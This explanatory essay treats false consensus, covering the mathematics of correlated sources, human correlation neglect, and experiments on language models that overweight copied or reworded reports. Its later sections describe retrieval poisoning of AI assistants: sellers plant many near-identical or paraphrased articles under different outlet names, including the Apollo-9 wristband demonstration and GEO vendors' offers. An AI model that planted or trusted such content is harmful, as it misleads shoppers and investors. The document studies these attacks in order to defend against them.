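False consensus can arise without a plot. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) cites research on blogs that deny climate change. More than 80% of them relied on one person, who claimed to be an expert on polar bears but had done no relevant research. The bloggers may all have been sincere, but someone who read ten of these blogs would mostly have been reading one person's opinion.

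Psychologists use a similar name, the "false consensus effect", for people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their views. In a 1977 study, Lee Ross and colleagues asked Stanford students to walk around campus wearing a sandwich board that read "Repent". According to SPSP, a society of social psychologists, both the students who agreed and those who refused thought a clear majority of others would make the same choice they did. The students misjudged what other people thought, whereas a reader taken in by a false consensus correctly sees that the sources agree but misunderstands why they do.

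Honest sources can also agree and be wrong. If three people separately test a bad chair, and each has a 35% chance of wrongly liking it, all three will like it about 4% of the time by chance. Some sources are only partly independent. Three testers who have never met might each sit in the chair for a single day and miss that its foam collapses within a year. They didn't copy each other, but their mistakes have the same cause.

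### One report, three reports and three copies

Bayes' rule gives the value of agreement in numbers. It works with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the reports = odds before × (chance of these reports if the chair is good ÷ chance of these reports if it is bad)

Suppose a buyer thinks the ErgoChair is equally likely to be good or bad, so the odds that it is good are 1 to 1. If reviewers are right 65% of the time, a good chair gets a favorable review 65% of the time and a bad chair gets one 35% of the time. One favorable review multiplies the odds by 0.65 ÷ 0.35, or about 1.86, which gives a 65% chance that the chair is good.

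With three independent favorable reviews, the buyer multiplies the odds by 1.86 three times. The odds become 6.4, or a probability of about 87%. Ten such reviews would give odds of almost 500 and a probability of 99.8%.

Now suppose that the second and third reviewers copied the first. If the first review is favorable, the other two will be too, whether the chair is good or bad. The chance of three favorable reviews is then still 65% for a good chair and 35% for a bad one, so the probability that the chair is good stays at 65%. A buyer who counts the copies as separate reviews will mistakenly put that probability at 87%.

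### Sources that share some of their information

Most sources are only partly independent of each other. In a hypothetical example, ten websites estimate the battery life of a pair of headphones. Their errors follow a normal distribution of the same width, and the errors of any two websites have a correlation of ρ (0 if unrelated, 1 if identical).

Averaging *m* independent estimates reduces the variance of the error, a measure of its spread, from σ² to σ²/*m*. Averaging *k* correlated estimates reduces it only to σ²[1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]/*k*. Setting the two equal shows how many independent sources the correlated ones are worth:

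*m* = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) credits this formula to *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985). Ten sources with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8, independent sources. As more sources are added, the equivalent number approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 2 at this correlation.

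| Correlation between errors | 3 sources are worth | 10 sources are worth | 100 sources are worth | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Someone who has read one of these websites would therefore learn more from one independent measurement than from nine more websites whose errors have a correlation of 0.5.

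Reports that only call a product good or bad need a different calculation, but the result is similar. Shao and colleagues did this calculation for reports that are right 65% of the time, as part of a test of language models. Three agreeing reports from one source count as 1.70 independent reports if their correlation is 0.3, and as 1.27 if it is 0.6. The probability that they are right about the chair is then 74% or 69%, compared with 87% for three independent reviews and 65% for three copies of one review.

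Buyers can't use these formulas directly because they don't know the correlation. But the formulas show that the correlation can matter much more than the number of sources.

### When one seller may have arranged every report

A copied review is at least as good evidence as the original. A planted review can be weaker evidence, because sellers will arrange praise for a bad product as readily as for a good one.

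Suppose there is a 10% chance that ErgoChair arranged every review the buyer sees, in which case all of them are favorable. Otherwise the reviewers are honest, independent and right 65% of the time. The chance of seeing three favorable reviews is then:

- if the chair is good: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.65³ = 0.347
- if the chair is bad: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.35³ = 0.139

Dividing the first by the second shows that three favorable reviews multiply the odds by about 2.5. For ten reviews, the same calculation gives 0.112 and 0.100, so the odds rise by a factor of only 1.1, which makes ten unanimous reviews weaker evidence than one favorable review.

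This happens because planted reviews always agree, whereas ten honest reviewers would all agree only about 1% of the time, even if the chair is good. The chance that ErgoChair arranged the reviews rises from 10% to 41% after three favorable reviews, and to 94% after ten.

The table shows the chance that the chair is good after a run of favorable reviews and no unfavorable ones.

| Favorable reviews | No chance of planting | 1% chance | 10% chance |
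|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 65% | 62% |
| 3 | 87% | 84% | 71% |
| 5 | 96% | 89% | 66% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 70% | 53% |

Two careful people can therefore read the same ten reviews and reach very different conclusions because only one of them suspects the seller. *Belief polarization can be caused by disagreements over source independence* (Young, Madsen and De-Wit, 2025) presents models and experiments that support a similar explanation for some political disagreements.

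Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same pattern in police identity parades, where a witness tries to pick the culprit out of a line of people. Based on earlier experiments, they assumed that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They also assumed that a few parades are biased, for example because the suspect stands out, and that witnesses at these pick the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. If one parade in 10,000 is biased, the evidence of guilt is strongest with five unanimous witnesses, and ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. If one in 100 is biased, and guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% certain. They connect this to a rule in ancient Jewish law that a court had to acquit a defendant whom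 all the judges found guilty.

Complete agreement is suspicious only where honest sources would probably disagree. If reviewers were right 90% of the time, ten favorable reviews would still multiply the odds that a product is good by about four, even with the 10% chance that the reviews were planted. Ten pages that all give a cable's length as two metres are no cause for alarm, but a buyer should be more worried if ten reviewers all rank the same office chair first, since people's backs and budgets differ.

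The calculation also assumes that the seller plants every review or none. Under that assumption, a single bad review among ten would prove that the seller planted none of them, and the other nine would make the chair almost certainly good. A seller who understood this would commission one lukewarm review, so a dissenting review is weaker evidence of honesty than the calculation implies.

Finally, the calculation assumes that good and bad chairs are equally likely to have planted reviews. If makers of bad chairs plant reviews 15% of the time and makers of good ones 5% of the time, ten favorable reviews leave only a 30% chance that the chair is good. If makers of good chairs plant more often because they have more money for publicity, the chance is higher than it would be with equal planting.

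### How people judge repeated claims

Yousif and colleagues tested whether people notice that a consensus rests on one source. In each of five experiments, 240 people read invented texts and rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a claim. In the first, the claim was that Japan's economy would continue to improve. One group read four articles in favor and one against, each citing a different expert. Another group read the same five articles, except that the four favorable ones all cited the same expert. A baseline group read only one article on each side.

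| Experiment | Four different sources, compared with baseline | One source cited four times, compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1. News articles on Japan's economy | +15 points | +13 points |
| 2. Student essays on a Swedish tax | +12 | +11 |
| 3. As 1, but people first identified the sources | +14 | +11 |
| 4. As 1, only people who had called different sources more believable | +20 | +14 |
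| 5. News articles on a bear seen at a school | +23 | +4 |

In the first four experiments, citing one source four times raised agreement almost as much as citing four different sources, and the differences could be due to chance. Participants were fairly good at picking out the sources they had seen, so they hadn't just overlooked the names. In the fourth experiment, half of the participants said before reading that articles citing different sources are more believable than articles citing the same one. The table shows that even these people gave the repeated source considerable weight.

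They may still have discounted it a little. The six-point gap in the fourth experiment is based on about 40 people in each group, too few to rule out a real difference. A gap also appeared in the third experiment after Yousif and colleagues removed the most extreme ratings.

The bear experiment shows that people can discount repetition almost completely. If only one student saw the bear, four articles quoting that student are obviously no better evidence than one. With an economic forecast, readers might reasonably think four journalists chose the same expert because that expert is especially good. They might also suspect four different economists all used the same government statistics. The similar ratings could reflect these sensible assumptions rather than a mistake.

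*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) removed this ambiguity by using computers as sources and paying people for accuracy. Participants, mostly students in Bonn, guessed how many items were in an imaginary container. Four equally reliable computers each produced an estimate. In one round, the estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0. One group saw these four numbers, so their best guess was the average, 7.75.

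The other group saw the first computer's 12 and three blended numbers, 10.5, 11 and 6, each the average of 12 and one of the other estimates. Participants knew how the blending worked and had passed a quiz on it, so they could recover the original estimates. For example, 10.5 is halfway between 12 and 9, so the original estimate was 9. Someone who averaged the four numbers on the screen would get 9.88, because the first computer's estimate would count for 62.5% of the result instead of 25%.

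The median guess was 8 in the group that saw the original numbers and 9.1 in the group that saw the blended ones. The true number was 10, so double counting happened to help in this round. But in the basic version of the experiment, people who saw blended numbers earned about €2.70 less overall, almost half of what participants typically earned for accuracy.

Enke and Zimmermann call this error correlation neglect. They scored each person on a scale where 0 means no double counting and 1 means averaging the numbers shown. Most people shown blended numbers scored near 0 or 1. The error kept appearing, but its size is uncertain. According to their appendix, the median score was 0.68 in the basic version and 0.65, 0.39 and 0.24 in three other versions with the same blending.

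Tripling the pay made people spend longer on the task but didn't reduce double counting, so laziness doesn't seem to be the main cause. Double counting disappeared when the researchers simplified the task to two computers and one blended number. It returned when they showed more messages based on the same two estimates, even though the arithmetic was no harder. Double counting also fell when participants switched between rounds with original and blended numbers, which drew their attention to the difference. Readers of an AI answer are worse off than these participants because they usually can't tell which pages share an origin.

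The economists DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel had already modeled the effects of this mistake mathematically in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (2003). They define persuasion bias as a failure to allow for possible repetition in the information one receives. In their model, a person's influence on a group depends on how well connected they are as well as how accurate they are, and listeners count a claim more often when it reaches them by more routes.

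Experimental support for the model is mixed. In *Influential listeners*, Corazzini, Pavesi and colleagues (2012) had people communicate repeatedly through a network. They found that people who listened to many others gained influence, as did people whom many others listened to. They treat persuasion bias as an extreme case of a more general rule.

A seller who runs ten review sites is in much the same position as the owner of several newspapers. Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, model such an owner and find that it can manipulate readers who don't realize that its papers coordinate their content, even if those readers judge each paper correctly on its own. A shopper might likewise know how far to trust one review site and still be misled by treating the seller's ten sites as independent.

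### When repetition does carry information

Giving weight to a repeated claim can be reasonable, because someone who repeats it may have checked it first or chosen its source over weaker ones. Alister, Ransom and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity to Online Consensus Effects Within Individuals and Claim Types*, point out that when several people rely on one source, each may have judged it worth using, which is some evidence that the source is reliable.

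How much evidence a source adds by repeating a claim depends on how likely it would have been to repeat the claim if it were false. Suppose one reviewer praises the ErgoChair, and two magazines each examine the chair themselves before deciding whether to repeat the praise. Each would repeat it 80% of the time if the chair is good and 40% of the time if it is bad. If both repeat it, each doubles the odds that the chair is good, and the probability rises from 65% to 88%. That is slightly stronger evidence than three independent reviews would give, although all the praise goes back to one person. A website that republishes every press release would repeat the praise whether or not the chair is good, so its repetition adds no evidence.

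Repeating a claim is evidence for it when the person repeating it can detect whether it is false and would drop it if it were. Payment removes the second condition, even for experts. An orthopedic surgeon whom ErgoChair pays per article might know that the chair is bad and still recommend it.

People seem to distinguish independent sources from repeated ones when the situation is clear enough. *Source independence affects argument persuasiveness when the relevance is clear* (Alister, Ransom and Perfors, 2022) describes an experiment in which Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes (2022) showed people social media posts predicting the winner of an invented election. Four posts agreed and one disagreed, and the four cited either the same polling company or four different ones. People found the four posts more convincing when they cited different companies. Someone who passes on a poll result adds no new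 voters to the poll.

People make this distinction less reliably with other claims. In their own experiments, Alister, Ransom and Perfors used 12 claims, such as that narcissists are more politically engaged. People responded just as strongly to four posts that shared the same news article as to four that shared different articles. They gave more weight to different articles only when the posts made clear that each writer had based their opinion on the article, and even then the effect was very small.

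People also differ in ways the averages don't show. In the 2024 study by Alister and colleagues, 75 people each judged 60 claims. Whether the sources were independent affected the judgments of about a third of them. Three-quarters of this group found different sources more persuasive, but the other quarter preferred a shared source just as strongly. They may have taken its popularity as a sign of quality.

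People might discount repeated sources once they see enough repetition. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025) showed people up to ten posts supporting one view of genetically modified crops and one post opposing it. After four supporting posts, people were about equally confident whether the posts cited one expert or four. Between four and ten posts, confidence kept growing if each post cited a new expert but levelled off if they all cited the same one, apparently because people had stopped counting the repeats. But people could spot the repeats because every post named its expert, whereas a seller who plants ten reviews would put a different name on each.

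Even independent sources can mislead if someone has selected which ones the reader sees. Suppose an assistant consults 26 honest reviews of a bad chair, each with a 65% chance of being right. About nine would praise the chair. If the assistant cited only three of those nine, the reader would see three honest, independent reviews that all praised it.

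## How language models treat repeated claims

A shopper who sees only three of the 26 pages an assistant consulted can't tell whether the pages copied one another. The model that writes the answer has more of the text, so it is better able to detect copying. If it gave ten copies of a review no more weight than one, a seller would gain little by planting copies, even if shoppers suspected nothing.

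A model has to do three things to discount copied claims. Suppose the search step retrieves ten blogs that praise the ErgoChair. The model has to notice that the texts are alike, such as by seeing that all ten mention a "whisper-quiet tilt". It has to infer that they share an origin, which isn't certain, since ten honest reviewers might all have taken the phrase from the box. Then it has to give the copies less weight. A model can do the first two and still fail at the third, so asking it which texts are copies doesn't show how much those copies affect its answer.

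### From relevance to repetition

Early research tested which of two conflicting pages a model follows. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected real web pages on disputed questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed models one paragraph that supported "yes" and one that supported "no", and counted how often the answer matched each paragraph. The models, which included GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, mostly followed the paragraph more relevant to the question. Scientific references and a neutral tone made little difference. Adding just an opening line that said the text was about the question made the models follow a paragraph noticeably more often.

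Those models are long out of date, but more recent experiments by Vishwakarma and colleagues also found that relevance strongly affects which source a model cites first. Wan and colleagues could not test repetition because they used only one page on each side.

In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) tested groups of documents rather than pairs, using 1,635 yes-or-no questions with about nine real pages for each. In one test, four models read only documents that opposed their initial answer, either different documents or paraphrases of a single one. All four changed their answers more often after reading the paraphrases. A Gemini 2.5 model, for example, changed its answer in 76% of cases with paraphrases and 64% with different documents.

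When different documents changed the Gemini model's answer, it took 1.4 of them on average, compared with 2.2 paraphrases. So a second independent page may still have more effect than a second paraphrase. But the average for paraphrases could be higher because they changed some answers that were harder to change.

Naphade also asked Llama 3.1 70B which document's removal would change its answer most. The model named the right document for 26% of 200 questions, compared with about 11% for random guessing among nine documents. A shopper who asks an assistant which review most influenced its answer may therefore get a confident but wrong reply.

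*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) also examined whether it matters who makes a claim. The researchers gave 13 openly available models two tables that described the same fictional person, company or product but disagreed on one fact, such as the location of a headquarters. The models tended to favor government agencies over newspapers, and both over private individuals and social media users. The researchers then set one government table against social media in three ways.

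| What the model saw on the social media side | Average change in source preference (points) |
|---|---|
| The same table twice, from one user | 30.0 |
| The same table twice, from two users | 33.9 |
| One table that named both users as its sources | 6.2 |

In the first two cases, all the models came to favor the social media claim. In the third, they kept favoring the government's version. These models therefore responded mainly to how often the text appeared. One user repeating a table had almost as much effect as two users posting it, and a second user made little difference without a second copy of the text.

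Schuster and colleagues also told the models to assess the sources' credibility and that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". This weakened the effect of repetition but in most cases didn't restore the original ranking. However, the models had to pick an answer without reasoning first, and they read bare tables, which are easier to duplicate exactly than product reviews.

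### Reprints, rewrites and several outlets

Copies are common in ordinary publishing. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. The researchers labelled 150 of the matched pairs with help from an AI assistant. The largest groups were news-agency stories (52 pairs) and articles shared between newspapers with the same owner (40). Another 27 were false matches, mostly caused by shared text such as login pages, but removing that text hardly changed the 18.9% figure. The true share of copies is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and the search missed many matching articles outside it.

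The researchers then tested whether models treat copies as confirmation. They invented people, made up 80 false claims about them and attributed reports of each claim to invented news outlets. They then asked four models whether each claim was true. Llama 3.2 and phi4 are small enough to run on a personal computer. The other two, both Gemini models, are larger but no longer Google's newest.

| Share of false claims accepted | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
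|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Three differently worded reports | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three differently worded reports, with a note that they are rewrites of one story | 57% | 99% | 97% | 36% |

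It can be reasonable to accept one of these claims after a single report. The models had no information about the invented people, and they accepted true claims about them at nearly the same rates. People usually believe a single news report about a stranger too. The error is that the models accepted claims more often when they saw three copies of a report instead of one. The increase was very large for the two small models, and a note that all three reports were one wire story did not reverse it. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost everything after one report, so a seller would hardly need copies to persuade it.

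The small models also responded to the number of outlets. Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet, but 71% when the same text appeared under the names of three different outlets. A seller would therefore gain more by posting a claim on ten blogs with different names than by posting it ten times on one blog.

Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted three differently worded reports more often than three identical ones, so the similarity of the texts evidently affected the result. But rewording alone raised its acceptance to 100%, even though different wording doesn't show that anyone gathered the information separately. Rewording costs a seller almost nothing. The researchers' text-matching program linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the 600 rewrites by three language models.

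Gemini 2.5 Pro also failed to count the copies correctly when a note disclosed where they came from. Its acceptance should have fallen to about 64%, the figure for a single report, but it fell to zero, and the model rejected true claims about invented people as well. Metales and colleagues conclude that it treated the note as a warning. A false note that the copies were independent did not significantly raise acceptance for any of the models.

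Repetition still made Gemini 2.5 Pro more likely to accept false claims when it could answer "unsure" instead of yes or no, so the yes-or-no format didn't cause the effect. After one report, the model called 11% of the false claims true and was unsure about the rest. It called 59% true after three copies of the report and 100% true after three differently worded reports.

Oddly, the small models accepted fewer claims after ten copies than after three (44% versus 71% for Llama 3.2, and 50% versus 90% for phi4). They may have crudely discounted heavily repeated claims, but some of phi4's drop came from answers that ran out of space before reaching a verdict, and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no such drop.

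The models were much less likely to accept claims that contradicted well-known facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 16% of these claims after three copies and 31% after three differently worded reports. This fits Chen and Koudas's finding that search results matter more for little-known vendors than for famous ones. A new chair maker with no reputation is more like the invented people, because the model has little other information to weigh against the retrieved pages.

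### Recognizing a shared origin without using it

A model may fail to discount copies because it can't detect that they share an origin, or because it can detect this but doesn't use the information. Medical research can help separate these two explanations, since one clinical trial often produces several papers. A second paper on the same trial can add detail without providing evidence from a new trial.

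*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on cases built from real trials. In one case, the claim was that the drug erenumab reduces migraines, and the first piece of evidence was the main report of a trial called STRIVE. When shown a later analysis of STRIVE and a report of a different trial, GPT-5.5 correctly identified which one was independent of the first report in all ten attempts. But when asked in separate conversations to combine the first report with the later STRIVE analysis, it marked the analysis as independent confirmation in all five attempts. The other two original cases gave the same result.

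This is good evidence that a model can have the ability and not use it, but weaker evidence about which step fails. The first task told the model to look for a difference in origin and gave it two candidates to compare. In the second, the model may never have considered the origin, which would be a failure to notice rather than a failure to discount. Repeated attempts on the same text are hardly separate tests, so the result rests on three cases rather than 15.

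An explicit instruction helped GPT-5.5. In two later cases, Krishna and colleagues labelled the reports by trial and told the model to combine the evidence trial by trial. It then miscounted the second paper in none of its attempts, down from four out of five, and still gave credit to a separate trial.

Language models differ widely in how much their choices depend on whether reports share an origin. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models invented disputes between sources and changed one feature at a time. Changing the reports from sharing an origin to being independent shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.7's by 55, Kimi-K2.6's by 27, Grok 4.3's by 18, and GPT-6 Sol's by less than one.

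GPT-6 Sol is newer than GPT-5.4, so sensitivity to copying doesn't improve with every release. But its result may not be a mistake, because the disputes had no correct answer and it reliably sided with the source that had the better record. When the researchers swapped the records, its choices reversed completely, so little else could have affected them. If it treated reviews the same way, it might be swayed by one paid article in a respected magazine but not by ten new blogs.

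### Why counting each source once can be wrong

If models overcount copies, one fix is to tell them to count each source once. That rule is right for exact copies, but it is too strict for a magazine that publishes the verdicts of three testers who each used the same chair separately, because each verdict adds some information.

Suppose two magazines each publish three favorable verdicts on the ErgoChair, and each verdict has a 65% chance of being right. A buyer starts by thinking the chair is equally likely to be good or bad. How confident the buyer should be that the chair is good after reading the verdicts depends on how closely the errors within each magazine are correlated.

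| Correlation between errors within a magazine | Correct probability that the chair is good | Probability if each magazine counts once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (testers err independently) | 98% | 78% |
| 0.3 | 89% | 78% |
| 0.6 | 83% | 78% |
| 1 (copies) | 78% | 78% |

Counting each magazine once gives 78% in every row, but this figure is correct only in the last row. In the first row, this method leaves out four of the six verdicts.

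Shao and colleagues tested newer models on problems with this structure. Each problem had two sources with three reports from each, and the verdicts could conflict. The prompt stated which reports shared a source and how strongly their errors were correlated. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each answered 2,976 problems without further help, and all but three of their answers were within 0.001 of the correct probability.

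The researchers then told the models to use only the earliest report from each source and count it once. Both models followed this instruction in all 744 problems where the reports erred independently, and their answers got worse. The average squared distance from the correct probability rose by 0.044, equivalent to a typical error of about 21 percentage points. The instruction did no harm where the later reports added nothing to the first. A company that checked only whether its model followed the rule would have recorded a perfect score in both situations.

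The instruction was more useful for Claude Haiku 5.5, which overcounted repeated reports. The model gave three agreeing reports from one source the weight of about 2.9 independent reports, even when the second and third added no information. The instruction moved its answers closer to the correct probability in these cases, but further away when the reports were independent. GPT-6 Luna repeated the starting probability about half the time, as if it had read no reports. The instruction helped it a little when reports were independent, but it hardly ever followed the rule when that meant giving a different number.

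In a further test, the two strongest models also gave a paraphrase almost exactly the same weight as a copy, whereas reworded reports had swayed Gemini 2.5 Pro more. The models are from different generations, but the tests differed too. Each of Shao and colleagues' reports had a label identifying its origin, so the models didn't have to work that out before doing the arithmetic.

The models were less exact when the researchers described the correlation in words instead of stating it as a number. Claude Opus 5.5 came within 0.001 of the correct probability in 319 of 998 problems, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 435. Nobody could calculate an exact answer from a verbal description, but both models still took the degree of dependence into account. At a correlation of 0.3, for instance, Claude Opus 5.5 treated three agreeing reports as worth 1.86 independent ones, when the correct figure was 1.70.

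The best recent models can therefore discount dependent reports very well when told which ones are dependent. Web pages rarely include this information, so a model would first have to work out where the reports came from, and these problems did not test that step.

### Asking a second chatbot

Agreement among AI assistants is little evidence that an answer is true if they all rely on the same false pages. A shopper who checks an answer by asking two or three assistants could therefore still be misled.

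Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, tested a panel of three models from different companies: a Claude, a Mistral and a Llama. The panel answered 100 factual questions, such as which ocean the Titanic sank in, using five retrieved texts per question. The researchers varied how many of the five supported a particular false answer.

| False texts out of five | Questions where the panel gave the false answer | Average agreement (1 = complete) |
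|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 |

The models agreed about as closely when all the texts were false as when none were, so their agreement alone could not show whether they were nearly always right or nearly always wrong. It mostly reflected whether the texts agreed with one another. Agreement was lowest when most of the texts were false but some were true, so disagreement between assistants is a better reason to doubt an answer than agreement is to trust it.

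On several questions, Claude gave the right answer or noted that the texts conflicted, but the two smaller models outvoted it. A majority vote among three models can therefore be less accurate than one model's answer when the other two are weaker and all three were given the same bad texts.

Real assistants run their own searches, so asking a second assistant is more useful than this experiment suggests. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found little overlap even between the websites that ChatGPT's site and its API displayed, so two companies' assistants probably often read different pages. But the second assistant may find other pages from the same seller, such as three more of ErgoChair's ten commissioned blogs. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about teams of AI agents, which may provide much less independent information than their number suggests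 if they share a model family or a collection of documents.

Models also share some errors that don't come from the pages they read. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) puts the correlation between two models' errors on the same claims at about 0.25. The formula for correlated estimates, which fits yes-or-no answers only roughly, implies that three such models provide about as much information as two independent ones, so using three is still better than using one.

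Two more studies suggest that a second model is worth asking when manipulated sources aren't the problem. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families agreed on a wrong answer to only six of 198 hard science questions and none of 530 mathematics problems. When they did, they were wrong for the same reason. On one question, for example, all four gave an energy per mole when the expected answer was per gram. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared the errors models found when reviewing the same material. Two sessions with one model shared 52–62% of their findings, while sessions with different models shared 37–46%. Asking a different company's assistant is therefore probably a better check than asking the same one twice, at least for mistakes that come from the model itself.

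### From supplied texts to live assistants

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers chose the texts and gave them to the model. A live assistant has to find them first. A search engine may remove near-duplicates or rank commissioned blogs too low for the model to see, in which case the model's tendency to be swayed by copies would rarely matter. Search could also make the problem worse by favoring ten pages written to match the question over one careful test. The 18.9% figure isn't evidence either way, since it describes news articles from 2017 to 2019, not the pages an assistant retrieves about chairs.

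Live assistants also have more information than the models tested by Wan and colleagues and by Naphade, which were not given the pages' web addresses or publication dates. An assistant that finds ten unfamiliar websites, all registered in the same month, might treat them as suspect and search again. Whether current products do this is unknown. Letting models reason step by step made almost no difference in Naphade's tests, but the strongest recent models may behave differently.

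The tasks were also simpler than shopping. The models only had to judge whether a claim was true or false, whereas ten planted reviews might move the ErgoChair from fourth place to second in a recommendation, or add a sentence about its lumbar support. None of these experiments measured such shifts. To test this directly, researchers would need to put two fictional chairs on the live web, one with ten copied reviews and the other with ten written separately by different people, and count how often each assistant recommended each chair.

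## Documented cases of manufactured agreement

A Chinese television programme carried out roughly half of that experiment in March 2026. It showed an industry insider using planted articles to promote an invented product on the live web, without a second product for comparison. Journalists and security companies documented several other cases that year. These cases work in different ways, though people often call them all "poisoning".

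| Type | What misleads the assistant | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted pages that agree | Several pages that look separate but have one origin | Articles praising a wristband that doesn't exist |
| A lone page | The only page on a subject, with nothing to contradict it | A reporter's claim to be a hot-dog-eating champion |
| Hidden instructions | Text meant for the assistant, not the reader | Links that tell an assistant to trust a company |
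| Impostor shops | A website that poses as another company's | Copies of well-known retailers' sites |

In the strict sense, false consensus means several planted pages that agree, so that the assistant finds sources that seem to confirm one another. This excludes a single page, a hidden instruction, which could work even if every web page were genuine, and an impostor shop, which can take a customer's money without anyone else recommending it.

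### The Apollo-9 wristband

Every March 15, China's state broadcaster CCTV airs an evening program on companies it accuses of cheating consumers. One segment in 2026 was about generative engine optimization (GEO). According to CCTV's written account, published by Huanqiu as *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒”*, an insider bought a GEO program on a shopping site and invented a smart wristband, the Apollo-9, with features such as "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black-hole-level battery life". The program wrote more than ten promotional articles, with made-up customer comments and a rating that put the wristband first in its industry.

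The insider first published two of the articles. Two hours later, he asked one assistant what the Apollo-9 was like. Drawing on an article he had published that morning, the assistant praised the Apollo-9's health monitoring, repeated the impossible features and concluded that it would suit older people and health enthusiasts.

Over three days, the insider then published 11 more articles, which posed as eight expert reviews, two industry rankings and one user review. He asked AI assistants to recommend a smart health wristband, without naming one. Two recommended the Apollo-9 and placed it near the top of their lists. This result is more worrying than the earlier one, because the assistants could have recommended real wristbands instead. In the earlier test, the question named the Apollo-9, so the only relevant pages were the insider's own.

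News reports differ, mostly because some merged the two stages. Cheng (2026) wrote in China Daily's *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* that reporters invented the wristband and that two assistants recommended it within hours of the publication of more than a dozen articles. City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI* (2026) gives the same sequence as CCTV's text. "Within hours" is right for the question that named the product, and "within days" for the general question. The insider published two articles before the first question and 13 in total.

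The demonstration shows that planted articles can get an invented product recommended, but not how easily. CCTV's account leaves out how many assistants the insider asked and how often he repeated the question, so the two that recommended the Apollo-9 might have been two out of two or two out of ten. He apparently didn't ask the general question after the first two articles, so the other 11 may have made no difference.

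Jungco (2026) reports in *China Probe* that CCTV didn't name the two assistants. ByteDance said its chatbot, Doubao, was unaffected by such systems. Alibaba said the core reasoning capability of its Qwen model was unaffected, but a model can repeat a planted page even when its reasoning is intact.

These news reports all retell one broadcast, so their agreement adds little evidence that the demonstration happened as CCTV described it. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, points out that the insider staged the demonstration for CCTV during an official campaign about the dangers of AI. Four days earlier, a senior political adviser had warned in the party newspaper People's Daily about "model poisoning" and "value infiltration", a phrase associated with fears of Western influence. CCTV therefore had reason to choose a dramatic example. Still, China Media Project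 accepts that the danger to consumers is real.

### What the sellers promise

CCTV's reporters also talked to companies that sell GEO. These companies claimed they could turn a client's advert into the "standard answer" that assistants give. One manager, surnamed Wang, said his firm had served more than 200 clients in a year and could get a product into the top three on any platform. Another seller relied on false consensus, saying that an assistant compares information from several sources and then naturally puts the client first.

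The head of the company behind the insider's software, surnamed Li, said on hidden camera, "We in the GEO industry are basically poisoning [AI]" (Jungco's English version). He said every business likes the practice but hopes its rivals won't use it, and that it can also damage a competitor's reputation. He gave the example of phone makers, who compete for the five or ten places in an answer. If each spends perhaps 100 million yuan a year on advertising, he reasoned, it can afford a few million for planted content.

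Li may have thought he was talking to a customer, which would have given him a reason to exaggerate how common the practice is to make a sale. His admission still sounds more credible than an advert. The prices are easier to check, and according to China Media Project, three-month subscriptions to GEO services on Chinese shopping sites cost from about $520 to $4,765.

In August 2026, Caixin Global, a Chinese business news outlet, reported on a similar service aimed at investors. A GEO executive told Caixin that listed companies, their public relations firms and GEO vendors now meet before earnings announcements. The vendors check how assistants answer the questions investors are likely to ask, then spread content that supports the company's version. Some clients want to bury bad coverage, and others want to harm a competitor. The service costs about 50,000 yuan (roughly $7,000) a quarter.

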